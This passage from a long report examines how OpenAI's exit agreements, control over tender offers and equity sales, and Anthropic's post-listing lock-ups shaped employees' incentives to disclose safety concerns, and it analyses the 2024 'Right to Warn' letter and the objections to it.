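The memo of 23 May explicitly covered people who had not signed, so by OpenAI's account Kokotajlo kept his vested units. In the LessWrong discussion, simeon_c later wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to "give back" the units. This claim is second-hand, and it may mean that OpenAI withdrew a threat to take the units rather than returned units it had taken. Keeping the units also does not mean that he could sell them.

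When he made his decision in April, he had every reason to believe that it would cost him most of what his family owned, and he could not have known that the company would change its policy within weeks.

### Whether OpenAI ever cancelled vested equity

OpenAI has consistently said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and Vox's documents contain no example of it doing so. The statement could well be true, but it does not show that OpenAI was unwilling to carry out the threat. It would probably also be true if the threat had worked, because OpenAI would have had nobody to punish if nearly everyone signed and then said nothing critical.

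Refusals are more informative, because a refusal forced OpenAI to decide how to respond. The company said that some people had kept their equity without signing, which would count in its favour, but it did not say how many. Kokotajlo's deadline had not passed, so his case does not show what OpenAI would have done once it had. OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel the units of the man who hired a lawyer and instead threatened to exclude him from sales. That suggests it doubted that it could cancel his units, or did not want to, but it was clearly still willing to use his equity to pressure him to sign.

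### What the executives knew

The incorporation papers cast doubt on Altman's claim that he did not know about the clauses. Piper found that all three signatures on the signature page were Altman's. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that he knew. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the papers closely. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers draft, and a clause requiring departing staff to sign a general release would look routine to someone who assumed the release was a simple waiver. He could also have known about the clause without knowing that human resources staff were giving people a week to sign away their right to criticise the company. His phrase "this was happening" could refer to the clause or to that practice.

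The incorporation papers went well beyond a routine release. They allowed OpenAI, at its sole discretion, to cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and to choose who could sell their equity. These powers are unusual at a company whose staff get much of their pay in equity, and a chief executive would normally want to know about them. It is easier to believe that Altman did not know how the exit process worked in practice than that he did not know the company could threaten people's equity.

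The evidence about Kwon and Lightcap is more direct. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed the separation letter, which stated the threat in one plain sentence. Lightcap signed the restrictive agreement. Kwon told staff in May that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his responsibility. Altman also said that work on new paperwork had been under way for about a month. Yet exit papers dated 29 April and signed by Lightcap still contained the old terms. Even if the legal department needed a few weeks to redraft the contracts, OpenAI could have stopped pressing people to sign them the day it noticed the problem.

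Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, has since accused Altman of lying. In a declaration for a group of former staff who wanted to intervene in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was (Fortune, 2025). Markov may know things from his time at OpenAI that the leaked documents do not show, though he also works for a competitor. The judge refused to accept the group's brief because it contained factual assertions that did not help her with the legal questions before her, but she did not find that Markov was wrong.

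### Whether the terms were enforceable

A contract generally requires each side to give the other something. In the exit agreement, OpenAI offered to let people keep equity they had already earned. A former employee could argue that OpenAI gave her nothing in return, since she already owned the equity.

Under the incorporation papers, nobody was entitled to keep vested units without signing a release, so OpenAI could have answered that the units had always been conditional and that permission to keep them was worth something. But staff had agreed to sign a general release, a term that does not ordinarily cover a lifelong ban on criticism. If OpenAI could add any promise it liked to the release, staff had little assurance of keeping their vested units.

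The former employee at METR wrote that she later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Hilton pointed out that a lawsuit would also have been a public relations disaster for OpenAI. The company seems very unlikely to sue a safety researcher for making a reasonable criticism. Whistleblowers later asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to examine whether OpenAI's agreements were lawful.

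OpenAI could carry out its threats against equity without suing anyone. It could cancel a former employee's units in its own records, or exclude her from the next tender offer, and wait for her to sue. She would then have to pay lawyers to fight a very rich company without access to her main asset. If her equity were worth $4 million, even an 80% chance of winning would leave her with an expected loss of $800,000 before legal fees, which would be enough to make many people sign the exit agreement.

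### Whether an unused threat kept people quiet

A threat can deter people who believe the company might carry it out, even if it never does. For a former employee with only vested equity left, a 2.8% chance of losing all of it is as costly as the 2.8% price fall in the earlier example. OpenAI put the threat in writing, and she could reasonably have thought the chance was much higher than 2.8%.

According to Piper's first report, even someone who signed the agreement could lose their vested equity if they later broke it. Selling all their units would have ended that threat, but the promise to pay damages would have remained. The agreement could therefore deter criticism long after someone had left, especially if they had not been able to sell.

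The clearest effect was that most people signed, despite the short deadline and severe terms. It is much harder to tell how many of them would otherwise have criticised OpenAI, because many people have nothing bad to say about a former employer and others would have kept quiet anyway to protect their careers.

The former employee at METR gave the most detailed account of her own reasons. She was pretty sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it, and she did not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. Signing the agreement probably did influence her a little, because she wanted AI companies to trust her to keep her word. She thought three other things did more to suppress criticism: confidentiality agreements, the informal ways companies can make life difficult for critics and their colleagues, and researchers'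 wish to appear neutral.

Her testimony deserves weight because she had seen the pressures from the inside. She had also sold all her OpenAI equity the year before, so she had none to lose when she wrote. People who were still frightened of OpenAI would have been less likely to post about it on a public forum. Hilton, who still had a financial interest in the company, thought some former employees might have felt quite constrained, while others might not even have noticed the clause when they signed.

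Leike's criticism on 17 May, before OpenAI had promised to release anyone from its exit agreements, shows that the threat did not silence everyone. But he had only just resigned, and may not yet have signed an agreement or decided whether to.

The agreements probably had less effect on current employees, at least before Piper's report, because many of them did not know what they would have to sign when they left. After 17 May 2024 they all knew that the company had been prepared to threaten vested equity. OpenAI withdrew the threat to cancel it within a week, but an employee who had read the leaked documents might still wonder what the company would do the next time someone embarrassed it.

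The LessWrong post also raised a concern about former staff who went on to advise governments or test AI models for safety, including some at the American and British AI safety institutes. If they had signed, they were secretly bound not to disparage a company they might have to assess. Hilton replied that most of these jobs did not involve publicly criticising companies, and that several required people to give up their equity anyway. Giving up the equity would have removed the threat to their units, but they would still have been bound by their promise to stay silent. An evaluator can do honest work under such a promise, but the people relying on her assessment would want to know about it, and the agreement prevented her from telling them.

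## Tender offers and the company's control over who may sell

In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel vested equity, but nobody could sell that equity without the company's consent. For most current and former staff, the only realistic way to sell it was through a tender offer. OpenAI decided when to hold one, who could take part and how much each person could sell.

### How a tender offer works

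Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported the terms of a tender offer that OpenAI arranged at the end of 2024. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share, a price based on the $157 billion valuation at which OpenAI had raised money that October. Staff could accept that price or keep their shares.

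About 400 current and former OpenAI employees qualified for the tender offer because they had received their equity more than two years earlier. OpenAI had over 2,000 employees at the time, so most of its staff could not sell anything. Those who qualified could each sell up to $10 million of vested equity and had until 24 December to decide.

Current and former employees were allowed to sell a total of $2 billion of stock, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. If they offered more than SoftBank would buy, OpenAI would let current employees sell their full amount first. Former employees would share what was left, with a guaranteed minimum of $2 million each.

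Suppose current employees want to sell $1.4 billion of shares and former employees want to sell $600 million. SoftBank's money covers everything the current employees want to sell and leaves $200 million for the former employees. If OpenAI cuts every former employee's sale by the same proportion, one who hoped to sell $9 million sells about $3 million and has to wait for the next tender to sell the other $6 million. If that takes a year, the delay costs her about $440,000 at the 8% annual return assumed earlier.

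### OpenAI's rules before June 2024

OpenAI had been much harder on people who left. It held three rounds of sales between mid-2021 and March 2024, and former employees could usually sell only months after current staff, according to internal documents seen by CNBC. In at least two of the rounds, a current employee could sell up to $10 million and a former employee only $2 million. At that limit, someone who left with $10 million in vested units would have needed five rounds to sell what a current employee could sell in one. Because OpenAI aimed to hold roughly one tender a year, this would have taken about four extra years.

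Former OpenAI employees who had joined a competitor could not take part in the official tender. They had to sell separately, either to OpenAI or to an investor it had approved. This affected many people with something to say about safety, because researchers who leave one AI developer often join another.

OpenAI said it separated current from former employees so that those who had left would not delay everyone else's sale. It also wanted to know how much its current staff would sell before committing to terms for the others. It separated people at competitors to protect confidential information. The law required it to give certain information to every buyer and seller in a tender, and in past rounds this had included detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft, its largest investor.

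The last reason is a good one, because a company would be foolish to send such information to a rival's employees. The other reasons explain the separate timetables better than they explain the fivefold difference in limits, though a company with too few buyers might reasonably put its current staff first.

None of these rules depended on whether a former employee had criticised OpenAI. But the exit papers, in which OpenAI threatened to exclude people who did not sign, also required anyone taking part in a sale to comply with all company policies "as determined by OpenAI". A former employee considering going to the press could not be sure OpenAI would let her sell afterwards. In late May 2024, one former employee asked the company whether it would exclude anyone from tenders, and in what circumstances. He had received no answer when CNBC published its report in June.

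Lawyers disagreed about how unusual this was. Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray thought OpenAI was playing hardball, but said that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over how they buy back equity. Larry Albukerk, who runs a firm that helps technology workers sell shares in private companies, agreed that companies have wide latitude if the contract provides for it, but thought that treating people who leave as opponents was bad for morale. Two anonymous lawyers were more critical. One called the treatment of people at competitors "undue pressure", and the other saw a plausible case that it penalised them for changing jobs. That case rested partly on a new federal ban on non-compete agreements. A court struck down the ban before it took effect, but California has long had its own law against such agreements.

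If Brayley is right, staff at many private companies face the same kind of pressure. OpenAI's staff differed in having more money at stake.

### The redemption clause and the $0 tax filings

Holders were even more worried about a clause in the documents of Aestas, the company OpenAI set up to manage staff equity. It let OpenAI redeem a former employee's units at any time, forcing her to give them up for their "fair market value" in cash.

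Each time OpenAI granted units, staff had to send the IRS a form giving the fair market value of the grant as $0. Former employees asked OpenAI whether this meant it could take their units for nothing.

The $0 value assigned to OpenAI's profit participation units was probably a tax convention. The units paid out only from future profits, so a holder would have received nothing if OpenAI had closed on the day of the grant. American tax rules often let people value such an interest on that basis, which helps employees because they owe no tax at the start. The $0 figure has little to do with what the units are worth years later, after investors have paid millions of dollars for similar units. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell at $0. It would have had trouble defending that price in court.

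A forced sale at a fair price could still have cost a former employee a large gain. OpenAI's valuation nearly doubled between June and October 2024, so a former employee whose units it redeemed in June would have missed the whole increase, even if the company had paid her their full value at the time.

### What OpenAI changed in June 2024

Within weeks of CNBC's first report, OpenAI dropped most of these rules. It told staff that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, and that former employees at competitors could join the official tender on the same terms as other former employees, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*. It also promised not to enforce any clause that forced people to sell at fair market value, and to rewrite the documents to reflect this.

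Current staff kept their priority if a tender attracted too many sellers. OpenAI still decided whether to hold a tender, which it had said would depend on how the company and the market were doing. CNBC reported no promise to drop the requirement that sellers comply with company policies.

OpenAI seems to have followed the new rules in their first test, the sale at the end of 2024. Former employees had the same $10 million limit as current employees, and those working at competitors apparently qualified. Goldman pointed out that this group could include Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic. Leaving OpenAI still made it harder to sell, but the likely cost had shrunk to about the $440,000 in the example above, and it would be the same whether or not a former employee spoke out.

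### The sales of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 people sold the full amount. They received about a third of the money, and the other sellers averaged roughly $8 million each before tax.

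Fortune (2025) named Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer as the intended buyers in an earlier OpenAI share sale. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) reported that OpenAI held another sale of about $7 billion in August 2026, this time buying the shares with its own money. A buyback is less likely to collapse if bad news frightens outside investors. It also gives the company even more control, since it is both buyer and organiser.

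Anthropic began later and on a smaller scale. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, its first buyback, in May 2025, let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each. An employee with $5 million in shares could therefore sell at most $1 million in that buyback.

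| Sale | Valuation | Buyer | Limit per person | Total sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157 billion | SoftBank | $10 million | about $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $61.5 billion | Anthropic | 20% of holding, up to $2 million | several hundred million dollars planned |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | outside investors | $30 million | $6.6 billion |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | OpenAI | not reported | about $7 billion |

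Early in 2026 Anthropic planned another tender at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Staff reportedly sold less stock than the buyers were willing to take, because many employees preferred to keep their shares.

Keeping the shares turned out to be a good decision. Investors in Anthropic's funding round at the time paid the equivalent of $25.91 a share, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), and the company listed that November at $83. An employee who kept $5 million of shares had about $16 million at the listing price.

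Company restrictions don't explain all of the wealth that staff have tied up in their employer, because some staff could have sold more and chose not to. They are more exposed to a fall in the share price than they had to be, but they presumably believed the price would keep rising, and someone who believes that is unlikely to think one disclosure would lower the price much.

### Whether cashing out makes it easier to speak

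Cash from a tender frees an employee from depending on her salary, and the first few million dollars probably matter most. The 75 people who each sold $30 million of shares would still be rich if they lost their jobs and their remaining shares became worthless.

Most OpenAI employees were not among the roughly 600 sellers. The company had about 4,000 staff in 2025, so even if all the sellers still worked there, they made up only about 15% of the workforce. OpenAI required people to wait two years before selling, so recent hires had no cash from their equity while most of it was still unvested.

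Regular sales also give employees a reason to delay disclosing a failure. OpenAI's last four rounds ended or took place in March 2024, December 2024, October 2025 and August 2026, nine or ten months apart. An employee who learned of a failure at a random moment in that period and stayed silent until after the next sale would have waited about five months on average. She might then be tempted to wait for another sale, especially as the valuation more than tripled between the second and third of these rounds and rose another 70% before the fourth.

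Her colleagues would also have a reason to want her to wait. If a disclosure just before the October 2025 sale had lowered the price by 2.8%, the sellers would have lost about $185 million, or around $300,000 each. An outside buyer might have postponed the purchase while it investigated.

Tender offers also affect who stays at the company. According to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years by June 2026, and employers use such sales to keep people who might otherwise leave in frustration at being unable to sell their shares. People who stay can raise problems internally, but they are less free to speak to the press than people who have resigned.

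On balance, tender offers probably make long-serving employees freer to speak and encourage newer ones to wait. How much this helps disclosure depends on who knows about a failure. A senior researcher who has already sold $10 million of shares may be able to disclose it on behalf of a junior colleague who has sold none.

### Giving shares away

OpenAI's staff also need the company's permission to give their shares to charity. OpenAI held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. The Verge Today reports that employees complained about this in Slack threads and at staff meetings. In November 2025 the company opened another round, about 18 months after first telling staff to expect one, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025).

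In 2024 OpenAI told staff that rounds for donating equity would probably be open only to current employees. The 2025 round also included former employees, which removed one more penalty for leaving. However, Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) noted that people had only a short time to decide how much to give, even though OpenAI was advising them to consult tax or financial advisers first.

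Some of those who sold $30 million in October 2025 put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, investment accounts for money irrevocably committed to charity. Such donors no longer have a personal stake in those shares, though they may still care how much the shares raise for the causes they support. When OpenAI was not holding donation rounds, even employees who wanted to give up their financial interest in the company had trouble doing so.

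### Where the listings stood in December 2026

Anthropic's shares, listed since 19 November, briefly fell to $80.01 on 24 November, below the $83 that investors had paid in the offering.

After the first-day window, staff cannot sell the next 35% of their shares until Anthropic reports its first results as a listed company, which Mint expects early in 2027. Up to 303 million other shares were due to become available on 15 December, but these belong to investors who each hold less than 0.5% of the company, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The seven founders have to wait longest. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explained that their shares are generally locked up for up to a year, although they can transfer up to 29% from about May 2027.

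OpenAI was still private, though it had announced on 8 June that it had filed confidentially for a listing, which lets the regulator review a company's finances before the public sees them. It added that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

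SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* links the delay in OpenAI's listing to the company's decision to focus on the safety of its increasingly capable models. This is the best evidence so far that safety problems can delay when staff can sell. It isn't conclusive, since companies rarely have only one reason to delay a listing, and OpenAI also found less investor interest than it hoped for in its latest funding round. The August buyback lessened the effect of the delay on staff who qualified.

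### What a listing does to the incentive

Once a company's shares trade publicly and the early restrictions on selling have expired, a former employee can sell through an ordinary broker. The company can no longer punish her by leaving her out of a tender offer, though it keeps its power over current employees' unvested equity.

Until then, the schedule gives Anthropic's staff a reason to delay disclosure. For example, suppose an employee had 100,000 vested shares at the listing and sold 10,000 on the first day. At a price of $82, a disclosure that lowers the share price by 2.8% would cost her about $207,000 if she made it before the first results. If she sold her next 35,000 shares first, it would cost her about $126,000, so waiting a few months would save her roughly $80,000. That is a small part of an $8 million holding, but it might be enough to make her delay disclosing a minor failure.

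The founders have the most shares and the least freedom to sell them, so they have the strongest financial reason to avoid bad news during the first year. They also have a lot of influence over what the company reveals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, which slightly reduces his personal risk.

Insider-trading law can instead give employees a reason to want failures disclosed. It forbids them to trade on important information that the public does not have. After the two early windows, most Anthropic employees can set up preset trading plans only during a five-day period around the quarterly results. An employee who knows about a hidden failure serious enough to matter to investors could not lawfully set up a plan to sell. Each period she misses while the failure stays secret delays her sale by about three months. She may therefore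 want the company to announce the failure so that she can sell again, even though the price will probably be lower.

This only works for large failures. At a company worth about a trillion dollars, investors would not care about most skipped tests, so knowing about one would not stop an employee from selling. And if she set up her trading plan before she learned of the problem, her sales can normally go ahead on schedule. She then has an incentive to stay quiet instead, because the share price will hold up better if nobody finds out until the plan has finished.

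Most listed companies let ordinary staff choose when to sell within set periods after each quarter's results, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. Anthropic's stricter rule has an advantage for safety. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises its employees, said that it lets executives discuss sensitive information more openly with staff, because nobody can immediately trade on what they hear. A company more worried about insider trading might tell fewer people about a serious failure, leaving fewer people able to object.

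Reports describe the rule as applying to employees. If it does not bind former employees, resigning from Anthropic could make it easier to sell vested shares once the lock-up ends, whereas resigning from OpenAI before June 2024 made it much harder.

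## What the Right to Warn letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. The letter asked companies building advanced AI to accept four principles that would let staff criticise their employer, report risks anonymously and, as a last resort, make confidential information public without being punished.

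Daniel Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, both former OpenAI employees, organised the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge. Lessig had approached Kokotajlo after Vox's report on the exit agreements, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers.

| Employer and status in June 2024 | Named signatories | Anonymous signatories |
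|---|---|---|
| Formerly OpenAI | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
| Currently OpenAI | none | 4 |
| Formerly Google DeepMind | Ramana Kumar | 0 |
| Currently Google DeepMind | Neel Nanda | 0 |

Nanda was the only current employee of an AI developer to sign the letter by name. The four current OpenAI employees who signed anonymously may have feared retaliation. Nanda had previously worked at Anthropic, and wrote that he had nothing to warn about there or at his employer at the time. He signed partly to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

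Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Hinton had left Google so he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

### Why the signatories wanted new protections

AI developers know a lot that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The signatories pointed out that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, no obligation to share it with anyone else, and "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

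Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories.

Hilton gave the example of a team that doesn't get enough time to do the work required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. An employee on that team would know that OpenAI had broken a public commitment, but she might have no crime to report and nobody outside the company she was allowed to tell. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites the letter, also says that a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol may not be breaking any existing law.

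### Criticism and vested equity

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism about risks. It also would not "retaliate for risk-related criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit".

The principle would therefore bar OpenAI from using an old non-disparagement clause to sue a former employee who argued, from published information, that it tests its models too hastily. The signatories made no exception for mutual non-disparagement clauses, which OpenAI had kept in force in May, so the company still fell short of the principle when the letter appeared.

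The part about vested benefits is narrower than it may look. The employee in the earlier example had $4 million in vested equity and $3 million in unvested equity. Four things might happen to her after she criticises the company:

| Event | Cost to her | Does the first principle cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company cancels her vested units | $4 million | Clearly |
| The company keeps her out of tender offers for five years | about $1.3 million | Arguably |
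| The company dismisses her and she loses her unvested units | $3 million | No |
| The share price falls by 2.8% | $196,000 | No |

Cancelling vested units plainly destroys a "vested economic benefit", but the company could still dispute its motive. According to Hilton, OpenAI had recently withdrawn a clause under which staff could lose their vested equity if they were dismissed on certain grounds, including breaching confidentiality. A company with a similar clause could claim that it was punishing a leak rather than the criticism.

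An employee excluded from a tender offer could argue that "hindering" is broader than "cancelling", and that units she can never sell are of little benefit to her. The company could answer that she still owns every unit and never earned a right to join any particular sale. Her reading seems better, and at least one signatory shared it. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders complained under this principle that OpenAI had not clarified whether it would stop its critics from ever selling their units.

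Six days after the letter, OpenAI told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been offered the same price, regardless of "where they work or what they signed at departure". It did not expect this to change. This went further than its answer to Vox in May, but OpenAI still decided who was eligible. A company can exclude people for ordinary reasons, such as not having held their equity long enough, so a critic who was left out might struggle to prove retaliation.

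The letter's first principle covers only "vested" benefits, so it does not protect unvested equity that employees lose when they are dismissed. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him just before his vesting cliff, when he had close to $1 million in equity at stake, according to thezvi. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit papers, and he refused. The principle would not have protected that equity, but it would have stopped OpenAI from demanding silence about risks in return for it.

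Other parts of the letter partly fill this gap. The companies would have to "allow" staff to raise concerns publicly, which Saunders took to mean that a company could not dismiss someone for a critical research paper based on public information. But the letter's only promise about equity covers vested equity, so it does not help a recent hire whose units are all unvested. The signatories were probably thinking of OpenAI's exit agreements, and eight of the thirteen had already left their employers.

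A fall in the share price comes from investors, so it isn't retaliation, and no promise by the company could prevent it. The company could compensate an employee for the fall, but the signatories did not ask for that.

The letter's wording has influenced later proposals. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for government approval of advanced AI models, calls the loss of equity a serious form of retaliation. It quotes the letter's first principle and recommends that whistleblower protections guarantee it. A law that copied only this wording would also leave unvested equity unprotected.

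### Anonymous reports to people outside the company

The second principle asks companies to provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees can check their anonymity for themselves instead of taking the company's word for it.

Saunders gave a good example of a reporting process, in which an employee's report goes simultaneously to every board member, to a regulator if the matter falls within its powers, and to a technical expert at a government body that has no regulatory powers. The bad example was a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and bury anything embarrassing.

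Sending the report to several recipients also makes it harder for one person to suppress. Saunders thought the independent organisation should keep the details secret but be credible enough to warn the public that it had received worrying reports.

Even a well-designed reporting channel may not hide an employee's identity. If only four people know that a model failed a test, the company can guess who reported it.

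### Open criticism without trade secrets

The third principle would allow staff to raise risk-related concerns with the public, as well as with the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from confidential information, a much larger category covering anything about the company that is not public.

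If executives said openly in meetings that they did not care whether their AI system made fair decisions, an employee could reveal this under the third principle, because it would not help anyone copy the technology. The principle would not protect her if she published the system's source code or used a public post about safety to complain about her manager.

The signatories also wanted companies to support "a culture of open criticism". Whether a company does this is harder to check. Saunders described a company that invites staff to post honestly about its safety work and then quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative. Outsiders would see only praise and might believe it.

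### When staff could publish confidential information

The fourth principle is the most contentious. A company would promise not to retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". What an employee should do first depends on whether the company has an adequate anonymous process, meaning one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation:

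- If it has one, she should report her concern there first. She can go public if the process fails.
- If it doesn't, she keeps the freedom to go to the public straight away.

In both cases she should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

Under the letter, a hotline that reaches only the company's own managers would not count as an adequate reporting process. Companies have a reason to build an adequate one, because without it they cannot expect staff to report internally before talking to the press.

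The letter sets no deadline for a company to respond. In an example from Saunders, company policy allows 30 days. The employee hears nothing, so she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. Saunders said the principle would not protect an employee who ignores a working process and posts a rant containing intellectual property.

Harder cases fall between these two. The company might reply on the 29th day that it has investigated and disagrees with her, and the letter does not specify who decides whether the process has then failed. Or the company might plan to release the model in ten days, in which case a warning after 30 days would come too late.

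The third and fourth principles also overlap awkwardly. For example, an executive's email ordering a team to skip a safety test is confidential but contains no trade secret. The third principle would apparently allow an employee to show it to a journalist at once, but under the fourth she should first use an adequate process if one exists. Saunders acknowledged that the principles were "not fully precise" and would need more detail before anyone put them into practice.

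### What the companies replied in 2024

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety and security committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported that it also mentioned question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with company leaders.

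OpenAI did not commit to the four principles in these replies, or say that its hotline reached a regulator or an independent organisation, as the signatories had asked. Ziegler answered that outsiders could not easily tell how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments, especially under such strong commercial pressure. He told the Associated Press, though, that he had not feared speaking out internally when he worked there between 2018 and 2021.

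Google declined to comment to the New York Times. *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, by Verma and Tiku, reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Washington Post. In July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. That was three days before the letter was published, so its publication cannot have prompted the change.

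### Objections and the signatories' answers

OpenAI worried that disclosures could reach "bad actors" and harm America's lead in AI, according to Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024). Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, raised a similar objection in comments collected by thezvi. He supported some kind of whistleblower protection but thought that leaks from AI developers could be "outright dangerous" even when the employee meant well. He would have preferred a policy that protected employees' discussion of risks as long as they revealed no confidential material.

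The signatories tried to limit this danger by protecting trade secrets under the third principle and by asking staff to use an adequate process first. But Saunders read the fourth principle as covering all confidential information related to a concern, and he counted trade secrets as confidential information. An employee who published too much after the process failed could therefore still help a hostile government or a competitor.

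Achiam's alternative also has a serious drawback. Hilton's hypothetical employee could say that she was worried about testing in general but could not reveal that her team had run out of time, so the public would hear her opinion without the evidence for it.

Readers of the letter had much the same complaint. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific allegation in the New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Another possible explanation is that the signatories had few dramatic failures to report.

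Saunders (2024) gave more detail that September in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, telling a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen GPT-4. He did not explain how. Some important failures can evidently be described without revealing dangerous information, though others may be harder to separate from the technical details.

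Achiam also thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged important. The term "risk-related" is vague. Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future, which would fit almost any complaint about an AI product. He responded that these were principles rather than laws, and that people could still tell whether a company was broadly respecting them.

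The companies could avoid the vagueness of "risk-related" by dropping the term and allowing all criticism based on public information, as Saunders' own copy of the first principle does. The vagueness matters more for confidential information, where a company and an employee could honestly disagree about whether a leak was justified.

Thezvi disagreed that the fourth principle amounted to carte blanche, but still thought it went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He thought employees should break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences, although companies should at least not sue or blacklist them.

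Achiam also worried about trust inside the companies. He said that staff had long been free to talk publicly about the dangers of AI because they did not share confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to share it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The researchers would then know less about failures and have fewer chances to prevent them.

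Saunders answered that nobody would need to go public if the internal process was fair and responsive. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who did not sign the letter, added that colleagues had asked for her views on the ethics of launches even though she might delay them. Her experience shows that product teams can tolerate objections, but Achiam was worried about leaks, and a team that welcomes objections in meetings might still exclude someone who might call a journalist. AIWI reports that two of the signatories, Saunders and Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, so at least one developer was willing to hire people who had signed.

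Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University, told TechRepublic that large technology companies were very unlikely to agree to voluntary terms like the letter's and enforce them. Several experts consulted for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) wanted regulation to require whistleblower protection, with safeguards for trade secrets and against abuse. Some doubted that even a legal requirement would work, because whistleblowers in other fields had suffered retaliation.

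The signatories had addressed their four principles to companies, but Saunders also wanted legislation. In his Senate testimony he asked for a clear point of contact and legal protection for employees who report problems. A legal right would let employees take their employer to court instead of relying on a voluntary pledge that the company might later abandon.

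## Evidence on equity and whistleblowing from other industries

Researchers have tested whether equity keeps employees quiet mainly by studying accounting fraud at American listed companies. They have found signs that it does, though nobody has shown that equity causes the silence. There is stronger evidence that employees respond to rewards and to the threat of dismissal, and some of it concerns workplace safety.

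### Stock options at companies accused of fraud

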